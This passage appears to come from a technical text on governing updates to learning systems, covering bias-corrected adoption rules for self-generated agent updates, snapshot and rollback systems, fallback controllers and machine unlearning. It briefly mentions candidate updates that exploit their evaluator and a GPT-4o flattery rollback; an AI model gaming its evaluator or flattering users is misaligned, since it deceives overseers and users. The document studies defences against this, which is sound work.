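If engineers can measure how much an evaluator overstates a candidate's gain, they can subtract the error before deciding whether to adopt the candidate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule that does this. The rule compares the usual evaluator with a more trustworthy reference procedure, such as an automatic check of the result or a panel of human reviewers. The evaluator's bias, b, is how much it overstates the candidate's improvement on average, relative to the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a bias of 0.25 is a quarter of the full scale.

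The rule first freezes the candidate and then collects two new samples that played no part in its training. The usual evaluator compares the candidate with the current version on n examples and finds an average gain d̄. Both procedures judge another m examples, and the average difference between them, w̄, estimates the bias. A naive rule uses only the first sample and accepts the candidate if

d̄ − h₁ ≥ δ

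The governed rule accepts it only if

d̄ − h₁ − (w̄ + h₂) ≥ δ

Here δ is the smallest worthwhile gain. The allowances for sampling error are h₁ = √(2 ln(1/e)/n) and h₂ = √(8 ln(1/e)/m), where e is the permitted chance of error in each bound. For the jth candidate, e is proportional to 1/j², which keeps the total risk at or below 5% however many candidates are tested. The full rule also limits losses in other abilities, requires fixed checks such as permission limits, and ends with a canary.

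Lonkar tested the statistical part in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten candidates. Each candidate had an even chance of being beneficial, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. The smallest worthwhile gain was 0.05. Both rules also required evidence that a second ability had not fallen by more than 0.20. With 5,000 examples in each sample and a bias of 0.25, the average results for the first candidate in a campaign work out as follows:

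| Candidate | True change | Change reported by the evaluator | Naive lower bound | Governed lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.23 |
| Beneficial | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.46 | +0.12 |

The naive rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. With ten candidates, about one campaign in 1,024 contains no harmful ones, so the naive rule failed in practically every campaign that contained one. The governed rule accepted no harmful candidates in any campaign. Its power, the share of beneficial candidates it accepted, was 65.7%, compared with 100% for the naive rule. The allowances grow with each candidate, and by the tenth, a beneficial one clears the threshold by only about 0.015 on average, so it is often rejected by chance.

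Larger samples helped only the governed rule. With 20,000 examples per sample, it accepted every beneficial candidate and still no harmful ones. The naive rule failed in 2,997 campaigns even with 80,000 examples per sample, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the bias.

The contrast depends on the numbers Lonkar chose. With a bias of 0.10, harmful candidates appear to make no difference, and the naive rule rejected them all. The power figures are also puzzling. Bias should almost cancel out of the governed rule, but with 5,000 examples the rule's power was 52.6% without bias, 76.2% with a bias of 0.10 and 65.7% with a bias of 0.25. Each figure covers about 15,000 beneficial candidates, too many for chance to explain such differences.

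The simulation shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold. Lonkar states that the simulation is not evidence about a real AI agent. Its reference procedure is right by construction, and the bias is the same for every candidate. In practice, the bias would be larger for a candidate that exploits the evaluator, so the rule needs a new calibration sample for each candidate.

The calibration sample also has to represent the cases on which the evaluator judges the candidate. In another test, the evaluator's bias was 0.25 but the calibration sample showed only 0.05. The governed rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with samples of 100,000. The same could have happened if OpenAI had calibrated its votes on coding questions, where flattery may matter little, and then used them to judge conversations about personal problems. A reference panel that enjoyed flattery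 as much as the voters did would not reveal the bias either.

Calibration requires many labeled examples. In Lonkar's planning example, the first candidate needs 67,651 calibration examples for each measure to reliably show a gain 0.10 above the threshold, and the hundredth needs 185,543. A team that can label 500 messages a day would need 135 days for the first candidate. The formulas behind these numbers assume the worst case, in which the evaluator and the reference can disagree as widely as the scale allows. Lonkar notes that bounds based on the measured variance can be tighter, which would help a spam filter if user reports and reviewers agreed on most messages.

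## Saving a state that can be restored

Some bad updates will pass every test, so engineers also save snapshots of earlier states. A snapshot helps only if the system can serve or continue training from it, which requires more than a copy of the parameters. Most of the systems below handle recommendation models, which are so large that saving a snapshot takes substantial computing resources. These models consist mainly of embedding tables, which hold a row of learned numbers for each user, video or other item. The rest is a much smaller neural network, whose parameters engineers call dense.

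### What a snapshot has to contain

Eisenman, Matam and colleagues (2022), in *Check-N-Run*, describe the snapshot system of Facebook, now Meta. Besides the parameters, it saves the optimiser state, some metrics and the position reached in the training data. A live system also needs the matching feature definitions, lookup tables and configuration. Each of these can spoil a recovery if it is missing or comes from another version:

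- **Optimiser state.** Many training methods keep a running record for each parameter. Adagrad, for example, divides each step by the square root of the sum of that parameter's squared gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sum of 10,000, a gradient of 0.6 moves the parameter by 0.0006. If the sum is missing and restarts at zero, the same gradient moves it by 0.1, about 167 times as far, so the first few batches can wreck the restored model. A sum from a later version is larger and makes the model learn too slowly.
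- **Feature definitions and encoders.** An encoder turns a message into the list of numbers x. Suppose a newer encoder for the four-feature spam filter swaps the last two features. The list still has four numbers, so nothing crashes, but a link now earns the credit of −2.0 meant for friends. The parcel message gets a spam probability of 0.07 instead of 0.40. Without any encoder, the system can't tell which word each parameter belongs to.
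- **Lookup tables.** An embedding table needs an index that assigns each item to a row. Another Meta system, which Matam, Ramezani and colleagues (2024) present in *QuickUpdate*, removes inactive rows before it publishes a table and renumbers the rest. With an index from another version, one user would get recommendations based on another user's row. With no index, the system can't find the rows at all.
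- **Configuration.** This includes decision thresholds and corrections to the model's output. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a ByteDance system that trains on only a sample of the items users ignored, and corrects the inflated predictions when it serves them. If training keeps one in ten ignored items, an item with a 5% chance of a click scores 34% without the correction. With a correction meant for one in 100, it scores 0.5%.
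- **Position in the data stream.** Without it, the system may train on some examples twice and skip others. A position from a later snapshot makes it skip everything in between.

The position in the data is hard to record because separate machines read the data and train on them. If the readers have fetched 1,050 batches and the trainers have used 1,000, restarting from a snapshot that records the readers' position skips 50 batches. Check-N-Run therefore sets the exact number of batches the readers supply before the next snapshot, so no data are in transit once the trainers finish the last one.

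Training pauses while the machines copy the parameters, because a copy made during training would mix values from different updates. For a typical model spread over 128 processors, the pause lasts less than seven seconds. At the default of one snapshot every 30 minutes, these pauses take up less than 0.4% of the time. The slow transfer to storage happens in the background.

A system whose labels arrive late also needs to save the features of examples that don't have labels yet. At 09:30, the spam filter still hasn't received the report on its 09:01 message. If a recovery loses the stored features of that message, the filter can't learn from the report when it arrives at 09:41.

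### Serving copies and training copies

A snapshot for serving needs the parameters, encoder, index and configuration, but not the optimiser state or the position in the data. It can also be less precise. QuickUpdate prunes inactive users' rows, which can halve the size of the tables, and then stores the remaining numbers with fewer bits. Training from such a copy would start without those rows or any record of past gradients. A training snapshot can serve users, but the system first has to repeat the pruning and compression, which takes time in an emergency. Engineers who want to restore service quickly and restart training soundly therefore need to save both kinds of snapshot.

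The model serving users may not match any snapshot saved during training. By default, QuickUpdate publishes 5% of the embedding rows every ten minutes and the full model every six hours, so most of the rows being served predate the latest update. Monolith publishes changed rows about once a minute but dense parameters only once a day. To reconstruct the model QuickUpdate served at a given moment, an engineer would need the last full copy and every partial update published since then, up to 35 in all.

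### Full snapshots, changes and logs

For a small model, the simplest method is to save the full state every time. A spam filter with 1,000,000 word weights and one optimiser number for each takes up 8 MB at four bytes per number. All 288 versions from one day fit into 2.3 GB.

Full snapshots are a serious burden for the largest models. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for models of up to 100 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size needs at least 200 TB, which takes about four and a half hours to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Facebook found that saving and restoring snapshots took 12% of training time on average, according to *Efficient Fault Tolerance for Recommendation Model Training via Erasure Coding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

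Check-N-Run makes snapshots smaller by saving only the rows that have changed. About 26% of one of Facebook's largest models changed in any 30-minute period. A differential snapshot contains every row that has changed since the last full snapshot. Restoring it takes only two files, but each differential snapshot is larger than the one before. An incremental snapshot contains only the rows that have changed since the previous snapshot, so it stays small. Restoring it takes the full snapshot and every incremental snapshot since, so it can't be restored if any of those files is lost.

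Let S₁ to Sᵢ be the sizes of the differential snapshots since the last full one, as fractions of a full snapshot. Check-N-Run makes a new full snapshot when

1 + S₁ + … + Sᵢ ≤ (i + 1) · Sᵢ

The left side estimates the total size of the next i + 1 snapshots if the first of them is full, assuming the next cycle resembles the last. The right side is the minimum total size if all i + 1 are differential. If the sizes so far are 0.26, 0.35, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.51, the left side is 3.01 and the right side is 3.06, so the next snapshot is full.

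Check-N-Run also stores the numbers with fewer bits. Together, the two methods cut write bandwidth by a factor of 6 to 17 and storage space by a factor of 2.5 to 8, while keeping the loss of accuracy within Facebook's limit of 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues object to approximate snapshots in general, citing engineers who told them that even a possible loss of accuracy makes faults in live models harder to trace.

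The space saved by storing only changes depends on the model. In the model that Matam and colleagues studied, 58% of the rows changed within ten minutes.

A third method is to log every change to the parameters, which would let engineers return to any moment. Zhang and colleagues reject this for large recommendation models because training produces changes faster than storage can record them. A log of the incoming examples is much smaller. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, simulated a service with 50 TB of embedding tables and 25 GB of new training data every five minutes. If 10% of the tables change in ten minutes, as they measured on a ByteDance model, the changed rows take up 5 TB and the new examples 50 GB. To restore the model from this log, the system has to load a snapshot and train it on the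 examples logged since.

### Snapshots made for hardware failure

Monolith publishes changes every minute but takes snapshots of its training servers only once a day. Liu and colleagues had expected to need snapshots more often. In their tests on a public dataset of advertising clicks, publishing more frequently had improved AUC, which measures how well a model ranks clicked items above ignored ones. A model that published every 30 minutes scored 79.80, while one that published every five hours scored 79.66. But when they lengthened the interval between snapshots to a day, they saw almost no loss of quality, though they reported no figures for this comparison.

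Liu and colleagues explain the result with a calculation. If 1,000 servers share the model and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one server fails about every ten days. If 15 million daily users are spread evenly over the servers, each failure loses one day's feedback from 15,000 of them. Liu and colleagues also consider a day's loss of dense parameter updates on one server negligible, because those parameters change slowly. Lian and colleagues agree that a model can usually tolerate losing a few embedding updates, but they treat any dropped update to the dense network as a serious threat to training.

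The calculation doesn't apply to bad learning. A hardware failure leaves the other 999 servers intact, while a broken feature or a poisoned batch can damage rows on all of them. Returning the whole model to yesterday's snapshot would discard a day's feedback from all 15 million users, a thousand times as many as restoring one server would affect. Losing freshness also matters more. On one large Meta model, Matam and colleagues found that delaying an update by seven hours reduced accuracy by more than 0.6%, 60 times the company's limit.

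Other recovery systems are designed to preserve even the latest changes. *FastPersist* (2024) writes a snapshot to fast local drives after every training step, with negligible overhead. *Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues) keeps snapshots in the memory of the training machines. When one machine fails, *CPR* (Maeng, Bharuka and colleagues, 2020) lets the others continue without loading a snapshot.

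Zhang and colleagues store a sum instead of a second copy. If three servers hold the values e₀, e₁ and e₂, a fourth holds p = e₀ + e₁ + e₂. When the second server fails, the system recovers e₁ as p − e₀ − e₂. This takes 33% more memory, compared with 100% for a full copy, and recovery was up to 9.8 times faster than with snapshots. But p changes with every update, so if the watch seller has pushed e₁ to a harmful value, recovery restores exactly that value.

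Frequent snapshots have the same weakness if each one replaces the last. If a system takes a snapshot every 30 minutes and keeps only the latest, a fault that engineers notice after an hour is already in that copy. Check-N-Run keeps only the last snapshot of each training run by default, although Eisenman and colleagues note that several recent ones are often useful for debugging. Ekko and a similar system, WeiPS, are designed to allow a return to an earlier version after a bad update.

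### How many copies to keep

Suppose engineers discover that the spam filter started to go wrong 72 hours ago. They need a snapshot at least that old. With hourly snapshots, the newest is less than one hour old and the second newest is between one and two hours old, so the 73rd is the first that is certain to be old enough.

Keeping copies at doubling ages takes far less space, with only eight copies that are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours old. The 64-hour copy already contains the fault, so the engineers have to use the 128-hour one, which discards an extra 56 hours of learning, or about 4,700 honest corrections. In the worst case, where the fault began just over 64 hours ago, the 128-hour copy would be nearly twice as old as necessary.

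Daily snapshots need even fewer copies, but the newest clean copy can be about a day old even when engineers find a fault quickly. The table shows the worst-case age of the newest clean copy.

| Schedule | Copies needed | Fault began 3 hours ago | Fault began 72 hours ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 73 | just under 4 hours | just under 73 hours |
| Doubling ages | 8 | 4 hours | 128 hours |
| Daily | 4 | just under 27 hours | just under 96 hours |

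If each full snapshot takes up 10 TB, the three schedules need 730, 80 and 40 TB.

A snapshot can't stay exactly twice as old as the next newer one, because both keep aging. Engineers can instead take a snapshot every hour and delete any copy whose older neighbour is at most twice as old as its younger neighbour. Among copies at least an hour old, each is then at most twice as old as the next newer one. Covering 72 hours this way takes up to 12 copies plus the newest one. If the snapshots are differential, engineers must also keep every full snapshot that a remaining copy depends on.

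Keeping copies for 72 hours may not be enough, because a 1% canary needed eight days to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.2%. Covering eight days takes 193 hourly copies, but only nine if each copy is twice as old as the next newer one. Engineers can also keep the nightly versions that reviewers approved, although those will contain any fault the reviewers missed.

### Live changes in a separate adapter

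Another way to preserve an old state is to leave it unchanged and store recent learning beside it. Yu and colleagues do this in LiveUpdate, a recommendation system designed for speed. For item i, the model uses the row

W[i] + A[i]B

W is the ordinary embedding table, which does not change between full updates. A and B form an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that holds the changes. In one dataset, each row of W had 16 numbers, but three to six numbers per row of A were enough to capture most of the change. The serving machines use otherwise idle processors to train A and B on recent requests. Every hour, they receive a full set of parameters from the training cluster.

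In tests by Yu and colleagues, LiveUpdate trained for three to five minutes of each hour, with updates every five minutes. On one dataset, sending all changed rows from the training cluster took more than an hour for each hour of updates, so that method couldn't keep up. LiveUpdate's AUC was 0.09–0.20% higher than with that method, and its adapter took up about 2% as much memory as the tables. Response times hardly changed. The tests did not cover recovery from bad data.

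The design would still allow a fast recovery. Setting A to zero returns every row to W without moving terabytes across a network. In the spam filter, the frozen weight for "parcel" might be 0.40 and the adapter's contribution 0.17, for a total of 0.57. Dropping the adapter restores 0.40 at once, but it also discards the good changes since the last full update. As a rough guide to the effect, the version of the model that Yu and colleagues left without updates lost between 0.19% and 2.24% of AUC over an hour, depending on the dataset.

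As built, LiveUpdate would give this protection for an hour at most. The training cluster learns from the same users, so the next full update can write the fault into W. The machines also share their adapters, and when several have changed the same row of A, the highest-numbered machine's version replaces the others. One bad row can therefore spread, and engineers would have to reset every machine. A saved adapter also fits only the W it was trained with. If a full update raises the frozen weight for "parcel" to 0.57 and someone restores the old adapter, the combined weight becomes 0.74.

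Engineers could keep W frozen for three days instead of an hour, which would let them remove a fault that began three days ago, but the adapter would then have to represent three days of change. In a two-hour test, LiveUpdate's lead over the method that sends all changed rows began to shrink 45 minutes after a full update, so a longer freeze would probably reduce accuracy.

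## Deciding on a rollback and carrying it out

Even with usable snapshots, engineers must decide what evidence should trigger a rollback, which version to restore, which parts of the system to restore, and what to do with the learner, the part that trains new versions. When updates arrive every few minutes or seconds, engineers have to make most of these decisions in advance.

### When to roll back

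An alarm rarely proves that an update is bad. Let p be the probability that it is, given the evidence so far. If engineers roll back a good update, users get an older model than necessary, at a cost of L_stale. If they keep a bad update, the harm costs L_bad. The general principle, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states it for classification, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Here, that means rolling back when

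p · L_bad > (1 − p) · L_stale

which is the same as

p > L_stale / (L_stale + L_bad)

Suppose rolling back a good update to a spam filter would add 2,000 mistakes a day, and keeping a bad one would add 18,000. Engineers should then roll back once p, the probability that the update is bad, exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, nine of every ten rollbacks would reverse a good update, adding 18,000 mistakes a day in total, and the tenth would prevent the same number.

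The threshold rises to 33% if the newest clean snapshot is several days old and would make 9,000 extra mistakes a day. The formula leaves out any disruption from the switch itself. If switching would disrupt the service as badly as 2,000 mistakes, engineers have to add 2,000 to the top of the fraction, which raises the original threshold from 10% to 20%.

To estimate p, the probability that an update is bad, operators need to know how common bad updates are. Suppose one update in 1,000 is bad, and a drift alarm goes off for 90% of bad updates and 1% of good ones. After an alarm, p is only 8.3%, which is not quite enough for a rollback. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, p rises to 89%. A second check that used the same user reports as the first would not be independent, so its alarm would raise p much less.

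A system that leaves a version and returns to it at the same threshold can switch back and forth. Suppose p hovers around the 10% threshold and is equally likely to fall above or below it in each five-minute interval. The filter would then change version about 144 times a day, and mail from the same sender would keep moving between the inbox and the junk folder. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) warns that alternating between two controllers can make a machine physically unstable. One remedy it mentions is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning stricter than the condition for leaving.

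A waiting period has a similar effect. If the new version can return only after the filter passes twelve intervals in a row, a return by chance alone would take about 28 days on average. In practice, neighbouring intervals resemble each other, so a chance return would happen sooner. The waiting period also keeps the system on the old version for at least an hour after every false alarm.

### Which version to return to

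WeiPS, a system that the Chinese social network Weibo built for its recommendation models, can automatically choose which version to roll back to. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2020) call this process "domino downgrade" or "domino degradation". WeiPS monitors the model with progressive validation and starts a rollback when a measure crosses a threshold. Because a single reading can cause a false alarm, WeiPS can first smooth the measure over several readings.

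Smoothing can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the threshold is two standard deviations above the normal value and a new reading arrives every five minutes. Independent readings would cross it by chance between six and seven times a day. An average of the last four readings has half the standard deviation and would cross it about once in 110 days, though the system might react 15 minutes later.

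WeiPS then switches to either the latest stable version or the version with the best past score, and staff can also choose a version manually. Switching to the latest version discards the least learning, but if an update damages the spam filter at 09:00 and the alarm comes at noon, that version already contains the fault.

Choosing the snapshot with the best past score has other problems. Suppose 72 hourly snapshots all have a true error rate of 2%, and engineers test each on a different set of 500 messages. The snapshots will make about ten mistakes on average, but the one with the best score will typically make only three or four, by luck. A snapshot from a quiet Sunday can also score better than one taken during a fraud campaign, and false reports can distort the scores.

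Engineers can avoid these problems by testing old snapshots on the same recent messages, including those that revealed the fault. If the fault persisted once it appeared, they can test the middle snapshot first, then repeat this in the older or newer half, depending on the result. Seven tests are enough to find the newest clean snapshot among 73. Yu and colleagues don't report how often WeiPS rolls back or how well its choices work.

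### Which parts to return, and what to do with the learner

Restoring an old model doesn't help if the fault is in the data pipeline. If a software release sets the address-book feature to 0, even the original four-feature filter gives a friend's message with the word "parcel" and a link a spam probability of 0.40 instead of 0.08. Engineers have to fix the feature or return to the earlier software release. If they restore the model, they also need to restore its encoder, index and configuration. Sometimes changing a smaller part of the system can reduce the harm first, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before its 24-hour rollback.

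Restoring only the serving model also fails if the learner keeps sending updates from a corrupted state. Suppose the healthy weight for "parcel" is 0.57, but false reports have pushed it to −1.00. At 14:00, engineers restore the serving model and leave the learner running. What happens next depends on what the learner sends:

- If it sends complete values, the 14:05 update returns the weight to about −1.00.
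- If it sends only changes, the serving model can end up wrong in the opposite direction. While honest corrections raise the learner's weight from −1.00 to 0.57, the serving model receives the same rise of 1.57 and ends at 2.14. A genuine delivery notice with no link then gets a spam probability of 0.79 instead of 0.43.

WeiPS's training servers put complete values for every changed item in a queue, and its serving machines read them. Each snapshot records a position in this queue so that a restored machine can continue from there. But the queue after that position also contains the bad values, and Yu and colleagues don't explain how a restored machine avoids applying them again.

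Engineers therefore need to stop the learner before they restore the serving model, and then restore the learner too. Before restoring the learner, they should save its corrupted state, which they may need to find the cause. They also have to decide which data the learner reads next. If it returns to its 09:00 state and reads the same log of reports, it will learn the same fault again. Skipping everything up to noon would prevent this but also discard about 250 honest corrections.

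### Ekko, step by step

Ekko, a recommendation system at the Chinese company Tencent, automates most of these decisions. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a production system with 40 TB of parameters on 4,600 servers in six data centres. The system doesn't validate updates before they serve users, so an update reaches all the data centres in an average of 2.4 seconds.

A 15-day test at Tencent gives a rough idea of L_stale for a 20-minute rollback. It compared a model that learned from current data with one whose data arrived 20 minutes late. With current data, the share of recommended videos less than an hour old was 3.82% higher, and users spent 1.68% more time browsing videos. The late model was permanently behind, though, while a restored one could catch up.

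To detect damage, Ekko runs a baseline model that usually handles less than 1% of the traffic and learns from the same data as the main model, but several minutes later. The model state manager compares the two models' results and classifies the main model as healthy, corrupted or uncertain. It reports a change only after observing the data for an extended period. Operators can choose the method for detecting anomalies.

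Witness servers preserve a healthy copy of the model. They receive every update but take no part in training. Each one logs new updates with timestamps and applies them to its healthy copy only up to a time t_max. That time can't be later than the last time the manager marked the model healthy, and it can't fall within any period of corruption. For example, if the manager marked the model healthy at 12:00, uncertain after that and corrupted at 12:04, the healthy copy includes updates up to 12:00 at most.

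When the manager finds corruption, it sends users' requests to other models that are still healthy. The rollback then works as follows:

1. The parameter servers, which store the model, stop accepting training updates for it. The manager waits until all copies of the model agree.
2. The manager selects healthy copies of the model's parts from the witness servers. Their times have to be close together, so that the parts fit one another.
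3. The witness servers find the parameters that differ between the healthy copy and the current model.
4. They write only those parameters back, with version numbers higher than the current ones. Ekko's servers keep the newest version of each parameter, so the corrupted values would otherwise win.
5. Ekko sends a little traffic to the repaired model. When its results return to normal, training resumes.

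The parameter servers hold the values used for both training and serving, so restoring earlier values repairs both the served model and the learner. If the harmful data are still arriving, however, the learner can be corrupted again as soon as training resumes.

In a test, Ekko returned a model to its state one minute earlier in 6.4 seconds, while loading a full snapshot took 1,157 seconds. Ekko's method is fast because few parameters change in a minute. Each of the five witness servers held 113 GB, and its 800-megabit-per-second connection could carry only about 0.6% of that in 6.4 seconds. In one of Tencent's busiest models, about 10% of parameters changed in an hour, so returning such a model to its state an hour earlier might take around two minutes.

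The 6.4 seconds exclude the time spent collecting results and waiting for copies to agree. Sima and colleagues also started the rollback themselves, so the test doesn't show how quickly or reliably Ekko detects a bad update. If detection takes half an hour, a faster restore does little to shorten users' exposure to the bad update.

Detection can fail because the baseline learns from the same data after a delay, so a harmful batch eventually damages it too. If the baseline is ten minutes behind and the manager needs 20 minutes of evidence, both models will be equally bad before the manager can decide. A spam filter that sends 1% of messages to the baseline would have only about 69 baseline messages to compare in those ten minutes. Slow damage is even harder to detect, because the two models are never more than minutes apart. A broken input field affects both models at once and may produce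 no difference between them.

A false "healthy" verdict also lets bad updates into the witness servers' healthy copy, so engineers need an older snapshot. They can reduce these risks by pausing the baseline's training as soon as the main model's state becomes uncertain, keeping baselines with longer delays, and testing both models on a trusted dataset.

### A faulty input file at Cloudflare

Finding the broken part can take much longer than replacing it. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, made much of that traffic fail for about three hours. The fault was in a file that lists the features used by a machine-learning model, which scores each request so that customers can block bots. Because attackers change their methods quickly, software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

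Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a database permissions change at 11:05 UTC. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which went into the file as extra features. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed and visitors got error pages. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't by itself explain how 60 features became more than 200. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which draws on outside monitoring, also links the errors to the bot-management system. The model had not learned anything harmful, and nobody had attacked it.

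An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many genuine visitors. A monitor that counted only error pages would have missed the problem.

The frequent updates made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each rebuild could produce a good or a bad file. The network recovered and then failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence, which strengthened the suspicion. An automatic system without a waiting period could have treated the first good file as a repair.

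The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the creation and distribution of new files, and by 14:30 they had sent an earlier, working file to the whole network. They also had to restart the software that used it. If they had replaced the file without stopping the creation of new ones, another bad file would have followed within minutes.

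When traffic returned, a backlog of login attempts overloaded Cloudflare's customer dashboard from about 14:40 to 15:30, and not all services were back to normal until 17:06. Bringing users back in stages, as Ekko does, can limit this kind of overload.

A simple gate could have prevented the outage by rejecting any file with more than 200 features and keeping the last working one. Cloudflare later promised to check its own generated files as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network.

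### Falling back to a simpler controller

An earlier version can have the same fault that prompted the rollback. At 13:05 during the outage, Cloudflare moved two services to an older version of its software, which had the same problem but did less damage. The Simplex architecture instead falls back to a separate, simpler program that engineers have verified.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a verified checker stops it from adding, changing or deleting items and confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead.

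A controller for a machine is harder to check, because nobody may know whether a command is the best one. Simplex therefore checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the well-understood control rules of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the second can handle.

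*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a neural network that steers a simulated rover around obstacles. The simple controller stops the rover and turns it in a safe direction. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake. With another 0.2 metres as a safety distance and 0.01 metres for sensor error, the simple controller has to take over before the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres. The neural network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, and the gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching.

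While the simple controller is in control, the neural network still outputs actions, which the system does not execute, and training penalises the dangerous ones. In 1,000 test runs without the fallback, the original network output an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it output an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The improvement was uneven, with the average reward slightly lower after 20,000 updates than at the start.

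Penalising the network's own mistakes was essential in another of their experiments, on balancing a pendulum. When the researchers replaced each dangerous action in the training data with the simple controller's action, the trained network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests. When they kept the dangerous actions and penalised them, the network proposed no unrecoverable actions in the tests.

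In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) tested a related system on a real four-legged robot that learned while it walked. A physics-based fallback controller takes over when the robot reaches the edge of a region set inside its true safety limits, which leaves time for delays in sensing and computing. The fallback steers the robot back into that region and then returns control to the learner. Unlike in the pendulum experiment, the learner trains on the fallback's actions as well as its own, which sped up learning in a separate cart-and-pole test. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the learner could keep the real robot safe with the fallback switched off. With the fallback on, the robot also stayed safe through kicks, sudden loads and a communication fault.

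Mao and colleagues compared six systems on a simulated course with rough ground and ice. Only their learning system, which took 45.3 seconds, and the physics-based controller running alone, which took 55.5, reached all four waypoints without a fall or collision. Two other systems with fallbacks failed, including a neural Simplex design. Mao and colleagues argue that a fallback built on a fixed model of the world becomes unreliable when conditions change, so theirs recalculates its actions from the latest sensor readings. They report only one outcome for each system, and their safety guarantee holds only while the difference between the physics model and reality stays within a set bound. Their system tries to detect and correct larger differences.

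Engineers also have to protect the fallback from the learner. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions in isolated virtual machines on the same chip, so a crash or an attack on one would not spread to the other. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the learned controller and the fallback both run all the time, because starting the fallback only when needed could take too long. Once the fallback takes over, it keeps control for a set period, which brings the machine well inside its safe limits and provides safe examples for training.

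A single cautious fallback controller can severely restrict what the learned controller may do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore proposes switching between several fallback controllers depending on the situation, which lets the learned controller operate in a wider range of states. Experiments on a physical robot with deliberately introduced faults support the approach. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of fallback in addition to testing and verification before release, especially where engineers can't fully verify a realistic learned system.

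For a spam filter, the fallback could be a short list of fixed rules, such as delivering mail from people in the address book and blocking known fraudulent links. If these rules misjudged 5% of messages instead of 2%, each hour of using them would cause about 1,250 extra mistakes. But engineers could switch to them without first finding a clean snapshot, and false reports couldn't change them. The guarantee is weaker than the rover's, because no simple calculation can establish whether a message is spam. The fallback also can't recall a fraudulent message that someone has already read.

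## Removing the effect of bad data while keeping the good

A rollback discards everything a model has learned since the snapshot. If the watch seller's false reports began 72 hours ago, returning the spam filter to a snapshot from just before them also throws away about 6,000 honest corrections. The restored filter would have no training on a fraud campaign that began yesterday. Selective removal, also called machine unlearning, is meant to undo the effect of particular training data while keeping what the model learned from the rest.

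### Replaying the log

The most reliable method is to restore a training snapshot from before the first bad record and retrain it on the logged data without the bad records. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this exact unlearning and uses it as the upper limit for judging faster methods, because the result is equivalent to a model that was never exposed to the attack.

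A live system has to replay everything up to the present, since even the updates after the attack started from corrupted parameters. Meanwhile, new data keep arriving. If the backlog is B hours long and the system replays data r times as fast as they arrive, it catches up after

T = B/(r − 1)

hours. With a backlog of 72 hours and a replay at ten times live speed, this takes 8 hours. In that time the system works through 80 hours of data, made up of the original 72 and the 8 that arrived during the replay. At twice live speed it would take 72 hours, and at live speed the system would never catch up. Until then, users need an older snapshot or a simple fallback.

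Replay makes the age of the snapshot less important. A replay from even the 128-hour copy in the doubling schedule would lose nothing and take only about six hours longer, if the log goes back that far.

Leaving out records doesn't help if the pipeline damaged records that were correct. For example, if a software release sets the address-book feature to 0, the users' labels are still right but the stored features are wrong, so engineers have to recompute the features from the original messages before the replay.

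Even a perfect replay may not reproduce the same model, because training often draws its batches at random and runs on parallel processors whose order of operations varies. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) counts removal as successful only if the repaired model comes from the same distribution of possible models as one trained without the removed data.

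### Finding the bad records

Sometimes the source identifies the bad records. Once the provider has linked the watch seller's 50 accounts, it can drop every report they filed. If the source is unknown, engineers can work backwards from the model's errors. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning*, built a system called KARMA that does this for spam filters:

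1. Users report misclassified messages, and an administrator verifies the reports and adds some correctly classified messages.
2. KARMA groups the misclassified messages by the features they share and looks for similar messages in the training set.
3. It removes a cluster of these training messages, computes a new model and checks whether the model now classifies the reported messages correctly.
4. If removing the cluster reduces the errors, the administrator inspects it before deleting it for good.

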